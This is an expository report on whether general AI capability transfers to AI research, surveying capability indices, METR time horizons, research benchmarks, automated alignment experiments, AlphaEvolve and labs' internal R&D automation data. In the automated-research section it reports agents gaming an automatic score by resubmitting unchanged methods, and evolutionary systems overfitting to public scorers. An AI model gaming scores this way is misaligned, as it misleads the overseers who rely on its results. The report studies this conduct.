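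The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It only scores models with results on at least four benchmarks. In 2026 Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian version of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The 90 per cent interval for a recent leading model extends about three points on either side of its score.

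OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167 in September, depending on the edition of the index. By November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain of 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5 was faster than the trend.

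*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that ECI points, like IQ points, need not represent equal steps in ability. The ECI also cannot show that general ability exists, because its formula gives each model only one capability to begin with. Evidence for general ability has to come from how well the formula fits the test scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks that are closer to AI research, mostly in software engineering, with some in machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs a model on the tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. It is a measure of task difficulty, and the model itself may take much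 more or less time.

The table sets horizons beside ECI scores for five models.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

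The first four horizons are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and METR's correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed relationship between task length and success rate. There is therefore no dependable horizon for the strongest models of 2026, which matter most for forecasts.

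### General scores and AI research scores

The ECI predicts METR's horizon well. Aigazine, an online magazine, reports that in an Epoch AI analysis the index accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the horizon. METR's tasks were not among the index's inputs when Epoch AI launched it, so the index was not simply being compared with itself. Single benchmarks usually do worse, with a median of 62 per cent according to chrisg777's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Some did better than the ECI, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their advantage was probably noise.

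The prediction is much less accurate for individual models. Aigazine gives a predicted horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, half of the 5.3 hours that METR measured in January. In the table, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about 50% longer. A likely reason is that Claude models are better at software than expected from their overall scores. Five models are too few for a useful correlation, and METR's estimates are uncertain, but this pair shows that models with equal general scores can differ considerably at technical work.

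Nobody appears to have published a correlation between a general index and a dedicated AI research benchmark across a large set of models. Epoch AI's principal components are a substitute. The benchmarks they cover include WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, and GSO-Bench, in which they try to make existing software run faster. These two benchmarks have weights of 0.26 and 0.22 on the first component, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Scores on small machine-learning problems therefore track scores on the other benchmarks about as closely as science scores do. But these problems are short, well defined and automatically scored, and they leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which problem to work on.

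Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate very roughly that each additional ECI point has been associated with about 9 per cent more productivity in AI research. They base this on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, from a period when AI coding tools and their users' skill were also improving.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

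Newer models beat older ones at almost everything. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any two tests would rank models released that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI warns that this improvement over time raises correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods with few models.

Release date can account for much of the correlation between two scores. If a general score and an AI research score correlate at 0.73, and each correlates with release date at 0.8, the correlation among models of the same date is (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²), or 0.25. If each correlates with date at 0.85, it falls to about 0.03. These correlations with date are illustrative, but plausible for a sample that covers several years.

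Release date matters less in Ilić and Gignac's sample, because the middle half of their models appeared within about 100 days of one another. Size matters more, since the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. If size affects the tests only through that factor, adjusting for size lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to roughly 0.67. So something besides size makes the same models good at many tests, though it could be the quantity and quality of their training data.

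The case for adjusting for computing power is less clear. If more computing power improves a model's general ability, and this makes it better at AI research, then comparing models with equal computing power removes part of the effect being measured.

Developers' training priorities are harder to account for. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

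AI models could still improve quickly at AI research in the contingent world, because AI companies have strong reasons to train them for it. But that training would need additional data and computing power, because progress in other areas would help little. Weak carry-over would therefore increase the resources needed for each step.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports from OpenAI's pretraining records that the company's models hardly improved at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the ECI rose from 126 to 153. If the figures are right, nearly all of that gain came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. In the contingent world, the gain would have come from practice on the kinds of task that the benchmarks contain,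 while in the deep world, the models would have learned ways of reasoning that also work elsewhere. The figures may be misleading, because OpenAI measured prediction on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

Developers can also train their models for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who release their models' weights do this more aggressively. WeirdML, GSO-Bench and several coding tests are inputs to the ECI, so the index partly measures skills that AI research uses. A general score based only on other subjects would be better for testing whether general ability carries over to AI research. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that an ability estimated from agent tasks partly reflects the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors.

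### Uneven profiles

In September 2026, the model with the highest overall score did not lead in every field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If a single ability determined all the scores, the same model would lead in every field, apart from measurement error. But the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so this one reversal is only weak evidence against a single ability.

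Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their general scores predicted. The mathematics gap had narrowed to less than a point by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The weakness in mathematics then disappeared quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 had solved less than 10 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level benchmark, while Fable 5 solved 88 per cent. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the two tests, so the figures may not be fully comparable. Such a jump is possible in both worlds, since Anthropic may have trained specifically for mathematics, or a gain in general ability may have brought many problems within reach at once.

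Specialised models have the most uneven scores. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B came out on the same day in November 2023 and are almost the same size. DeepSeek trained its model mainly on code, and it was among the best open models for programming at the time, but its ECI is 96, compared with 117 for Yi-34B, and the 90 per cent intervals do not overlap. The two companies' methods differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a model can become good at programming without becoming good in general. It provides little evidence about the reverse claim, that general ability carries over to a particular kind of work.

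### A comparison that would isolate carry-over

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers have not trained for, then checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. They would also need about 120 models of the same date to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 at the usual level of significance.

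An experiment would be more informative than a larger table. A developer could train three models of the same size with the same computing power. The first would get a standard mixture of data. The second would get extra biology, law and mathematics in place of some of the ordinary text, and the third would get extra machine-learning papers and code instead. The developer would then test all three on AI research tasks absent from their training data. If the second model beat the first by 4 points and the third beat the first by 10, training in other fields would have produced 40 per cent as much gain as direct training.

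Two versions of one Anthropic model allow something fairly close to such a comparison. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". General scores for both versions would show whether only the ability to do AI research had changed or general ability had changed too.

Cost is the main obstacle to the full experiment, since models cheap enough to train several times are mostly too weak to do AI research. A developer could save most of the expense by giving copies of one strong pretrained model equal amounts of further training in different fields. This would test only what carries over from the later stage of training, but according to OpenAI's figures, that stage produced most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

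## Experiments with AI systems as AI researchers

Giving AI systems research to do tests whether general ability carries over more directly than comparing their benchmark scores does. Research involves choosing a question, having an idea, writing code, running and debugging experiments, and judging the results. AI agents have become very good at coding and debugging but are much worse at judging whether a result is worth having. There is little evidence on whether they can choose a good question, because a person chose the question in nearly every experiment.

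### RE-Bench

In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that both human experts and agents attempted.

| Problem | What participants had to do |
|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Make a training script run faster without changing its results |
| Optimise a kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU) |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations METR had scrambled |
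| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller runs |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without using division or exponentials |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old model into a useful chatbot |
| Rust scaffolding | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems, using only prompts and surrounding code |

METR gave the starting solution to each task a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) note in *PaperBench* that agents could measure their exact performance during most of the tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82 per cent of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 per cent.

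With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. METR let both sides divide a long time budget into several attempts and keep the best, so 32 hours of human work meant four attempts of eight hours.

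Agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, who needed part of the first two hours to understand the problem. One agent wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did. But agents gained little from longer attempts, partly because they often kept to their first assumptions after results had contradicted them. The experts did better with more time because their later hours built on what they had learned earlier. Agents could still make many short attempts, but with steeply diminishing returns. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Each quadrupling of the attempts adds less than the one before, so steady gains in the best score would require the number of attempts to grow faster than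 exponentially.

### Replication and model training

In PaperBench, agents have to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 without seeing the original code. Starace and colleagues wrote 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria with the papers' authors, and a language model grades each attempt against them. With the same simple scaffold, scores ranged from 2.6 per cent for o3-mini to 21.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours (the best of three attempts), compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. On a slightly larger subset, o1 led at first but improved little after the first hour, and the humans passed it after about a day, which is similar to the pattern in RE-Bench.

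Some of the shortfall came from agents stopping too soon. When the researchers removed o1's option to finish early and told it to work in small pieces, its average score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0 to 16.1 per cent, and o1 moved ahead of it. The ranking of models on a research task can therefore depend on their instructions.

OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. In October 2024, the best agent did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9 per cent of them. By January 2026, the developers of an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reported 56 per cent. Many of the competitions are old and fairly simple by the standards of current research. No scores on RE-Bench, PaperBench or MLE-bench appear to be public for the strongest models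 of late 2026. CORE-Bench is an easier test in which agents use a paper's code and data to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates on it rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Newer tests of model training suggest that some agents now make better use of time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training material for another model. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, mainly because it got better at matching the difficulty of the material to the model being trained. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that an agent's results after the same number of hours depended on how much total time it expected to have, apparently because it adjusted its plans to the deadline.

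*1GC-7RC* (2026) gave coding agents seven training problems and a single GPU. The agents reliably set up training and produced working models. They tended to do better in common fields, such as classifying text or images, than in rarer ones, such as learning from graphs, which suggests that familiarity with a field mattered as well as general ability. In five of the seven problems, the winner led because of one unexpected trick that no other agent found.

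### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

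Speedups multiply, so the number of doublings is a better measure of research progress than the speedup itself. The human's speedup of 4 is two doublings, and Mythos Preview's speedup of 52 is 5.7. If every doubling were equally hard, the model would have made a little under three times the human's progress, although its speedup was 13 times as large. Later doublings are probably harder, which would make the model's result more impressive. But the human figure covers at most one working day, and a person with a week would presumably get further.

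Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and does not predict how much faster real training would become. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains large models. The task also leaves out several stages of research, such as choosing the goal and the measure of success, and a failed idea wastes only the time needed to run a small program.

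It is more useful for comparing models, because the starting code and the checks stay the same. Over eleven months, successive general-purpose models became far better at a real part of AI research. As with benchmark scores, the results cannot show whether this improvement carried over from general ability or came from training on similar tasks.

### Research with an automatic score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task closer to ordinary research. Each agent had to find a training method to correct one of ten faults in a small language model, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about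 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. They could read one another's results, but they could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed, using a geometric mean over several benchmarks. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored 0, while one that closed 40 per cent on both scored 40. This made it hard to score well by exploiting the quirks of a single benchmark. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large.

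For a human comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The unseen benchmark shows that the agents' methods work, but not what the researchers would have achieved with 150 attempts.

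In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI 156) wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI 158). In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score for good behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The final data set had only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 was improving behaviour rather than capability, and it worked only on ten faults that people already knew how to measure.

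Anthropic's own experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one had a similar outcome. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23 per cent of the performance lost under weak supervision. AI agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, so much of the gain may have been specific to the small test.

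Automatic scoring made all of these experiments possible because it let the agents learn from hundreds of failed attempts. But agents could also exploit it. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Many AI research tasks have no automatic score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on those tasks, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

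### Ideas before and after execution

Two experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues tested research ideas separately from the ability to carry them out. In 2024, they collected ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing and from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers, who did not know the source of each idea, rated the agent's ideas as more novel, at about 5.6 compared with 4.8 for the specialists' ideas on a ten-point scale.

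In the follow-up, published in 2025, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea that Si and colleagues had assigned at random. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the agent's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas. The agent's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Reviewers can easily see novelty in a proposal, but someone usually has to try a method to find out whether it works. The agent's ideas came from a model that is now two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with a recent one.

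In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the best agent achieved only 9.3 per cent of the improvement that human researchers had made on the same problems. Giving agents ideas from people or from other AI systems did not consistently improve their results, so the main obstacle was probably poor execution rather than a lack of good ideas.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from human ideas, but by then the agents were succeeding. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents' ideas may have become as good as the researchers', or the starting idea may matter little when an agent can refine it over a hundred or more trials. The second explanation fits another finding from the study, that agents often converged on one established approach. When the fault to be fixed was agreeing with users' false beliefs,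 98 per cent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique.

### Unpublished research questions

AI developers have also tested agents by submitting agent-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted some. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that acceptance depends partly on chance. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

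Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose reviewers who had already worked on the agent's research questions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One submission was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, paid access to GPUs, and the internet. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would review a conference submission.

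The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU environments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 team members who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in an endless loop of errors. But the authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

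The agents' first hypotheses were sensible, and both reviewers recognised them as similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried a handful of warning signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

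Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to try a different approach, although both had more than half of their budget for model use left. So the agents had good criticism but did not act on it properly. It is less clear how well AI systems judge research, because a tool that rejected everything would also have rejected these two papers.

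Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question, which they had worked on for months while the agent had six days. Several of the project's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will improve itself rapidly. But the agents left time and money unused, so a larger budget would probably not have fixed the papers' problems. Most of the same problems appeared when the tables experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

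More reasoning did help. In trial runs with the same model but no extended reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the authors. But the agents made the same errors of judgement in the trial runs as in the main runs.

Anthropic has some evidence that judgement is improving. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better suggestion in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Researchers in the middle of a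 project don't know which kind of moment they are in, so always following the model's advice could easily do more harm than good.

### METR's trial of developers

Tests of agents working alone do not measure how much the agents speed up the people who use them. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) makes the related point that MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench measure parts of the research process, but not how much a gain in research ability speeds up later AI development.

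In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the tools had reduced it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

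METR began a follow-up later that year, and its results suggested that AI sped programmers up instead. Programmers from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4 per cent less, although the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

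The original result is therefore out of date as an estimate of what AI tools can do. It is still good evidence that people misjudge how much the tools help them, which matters for AI laboratories' surveys of their own staff. The result also concerns maintaining familiar software, where an expert has an unusually large advantage over a newcomer. Much AI research involves writing new code for a single experiment, where AI may help more.

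### Search or general ability

An agent's success may come more from the search process around the model than from the model's general ability. A program that tries a million settings and keeps the best one can outperform an expert at one task and be useless for everything else.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a search process with general-purpose language models. Suppose the problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Following the description in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the steps are:

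1. A person writes instructions, a simple program that places the circles, and a scorer that checks for overlaps and adds up the radii.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scorer runs each new program and measures the result.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best valid programs to the database, keeping some variety among them, and returns to step 2.

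According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve relies on the coding and reasoning abilities a language model already has and does not train the model on the problem. The evolved program can itself be a search method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model mostly designs search programs, which then run many times without it, using little compute.

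Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one of the programs used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. That program must therefore have accounted for about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it 52 times faster would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

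On the two mathematical problems Google DeepMind tested, AlphaEvolve did worse with a small language model alone than with its usual mixture of models. It also did worse without its evolutionary search, so both the mixture and the search contributed. FunSearch, a similar Google DeepMind system from 2023, needed millions of proposals from its language model and gained nothing from a larger one, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and does benefit from stronger models. The two systems differ in other ways, but AlphaEvolve probably needs fewer proposals partly because its proposals are better.

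Other developers have matched some of AlphaEvolve's results with a much smaller model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles while running on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download. Only its full search method beat that result. A simpler form of evolution did not, and neither did prompting the model repeatedly without showing it earlier solutions. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems overall. A good search process can therefore make up for a smaller model on some problems. But Qwen3-Coder is newer than the models behind AlphaEvolve's original results and specialises in programming, so it may not have been much weaker at these problems.

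Knowledge from outside the model can also help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested a system that reads published research between rounds. In predicting the properties of molecules, evolution raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 without this reading and to 0.815 with it. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one experiment, the share of the gap that their agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran each version only once.

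*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four such systems. The most common change was an adjustment to a numerical setting, which ordinary optimisation software can also make. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to improve the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming-contest solutions on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had fitted their solutions too closely to the public score on at least 30 per cent of the problems. A rising score in these systems may therefore reflect a new idea, fine-tuning or a quirk of the scorer.

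Search is also becoming harder to separate from general ability. AlphaEvolve's designers fixed its search loop in advance, whereas the agent in *AgentDiscover* (2026) runs the search itself. If this approach works, a more capable model could do better at deciding what to try next.

Specialised search cannot explain everything that agents do, since it has no obvious role in surveying literature or repairing a GPU environment. But an agent that is good at raising a score may not be good at the rest of research. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents that found successful training methods for all ten of Chen and colleagues' faults, and also the agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. Cunningham and colleagues consider what would follow if this gap persisted. AI could improve quickly at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic research, and the kinds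 it could not do would limit how far it could speed up its own development.

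## AI laboratories' records of their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI record what happens when agents help build the companies' models, and both published some of this data in 2026. The data comes from actual development work rather than tasks prepared for an experiment, so it is more direct evidence than any benchmark of whether better models speed up AI research. But the companies chose what to measure, and in several cases they used their own models to measure it.

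### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that it can trace to Claude, which misses some of Claude's code. The remaining lines also include code that other software generated, so people typed less than 20 per cent. Company leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

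Claude can write a high share of the code without speeding up the work, because an engineer who writes careful instructions, waits for the code and checks every line may finish no sooner than one who types it all. The amount of code per engineer is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

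Oddly, the two figures also imply that engineers now merge more code from sources other than Claude than they merged in total in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, and if Claude wrote 80 per cent of them, the other 160 would come from elsewhere. Engineers now write less code by hand, so many of those 160 lines are probably automatically generated code or lines by Claude that Anthropic failed to trace.

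In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

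According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 types at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

A Claude model may rate Claude's work too generously. If the same rater judged both months by the same standard, this would affect the value of the index more than its rise. A cut-off between levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude could do 60 per cent of a typical task in February and 75 per cent in August, and a rating of "leads" requires 70 per cent. Many tasks would then move up to "leads" within six months, although Claude's contribution to each had grown by only a quarter.

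### How much help the agents need

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements.

One of these measurements compares agents' running time with human working time. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been shorter than the human total. Running time does not measure output, because an agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

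OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the claim about the intern, since the definition allows for human direction. But someone has to follow the agent's work closely enough to know when to step in. The count also does not distinguish short reminders from interventions that kept the task from failing.

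OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for several ranges of task length, but Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, reads the chart as flat. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* gives his wider case. Even a flat line would not prove that the agents had stopped improving, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may delegate harder ones as agents improve. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

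Anthropic reports a much steeper rise. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions too, and counted one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This is stricter than OpenAI's standard, which allows interventions. Staff may also have learned to give better instructions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large rise.

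People still decide what to work on at both companies. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that every type had grown since January, especially technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny part of it. A decision takes fewer words than a program, so the amount of text understates how much planning the agents do, but OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities.

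### What researchers report about their own speed

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI model, on projects they would have done anyway. The model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results, also gives an uplift of roughly 4. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May, respondents reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Part of the difference may be due to the model, since Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview before its release.

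All of these numbers are people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, and Cunningham and colleagues call 4 very likely an overestimate. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial, who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error at Anthropic would reduce an uplift of 4 to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for newer tools and different work, but the calculation suggests that a substantial gain could remain after the correction.

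### Amdahl's law

Large gains on individual tasks can coexist with small gains overall because research includes work that AI does not speed up. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for parallel computing, gives the result. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 80 days of that work become ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. The table gives the overall speedup for other cases.

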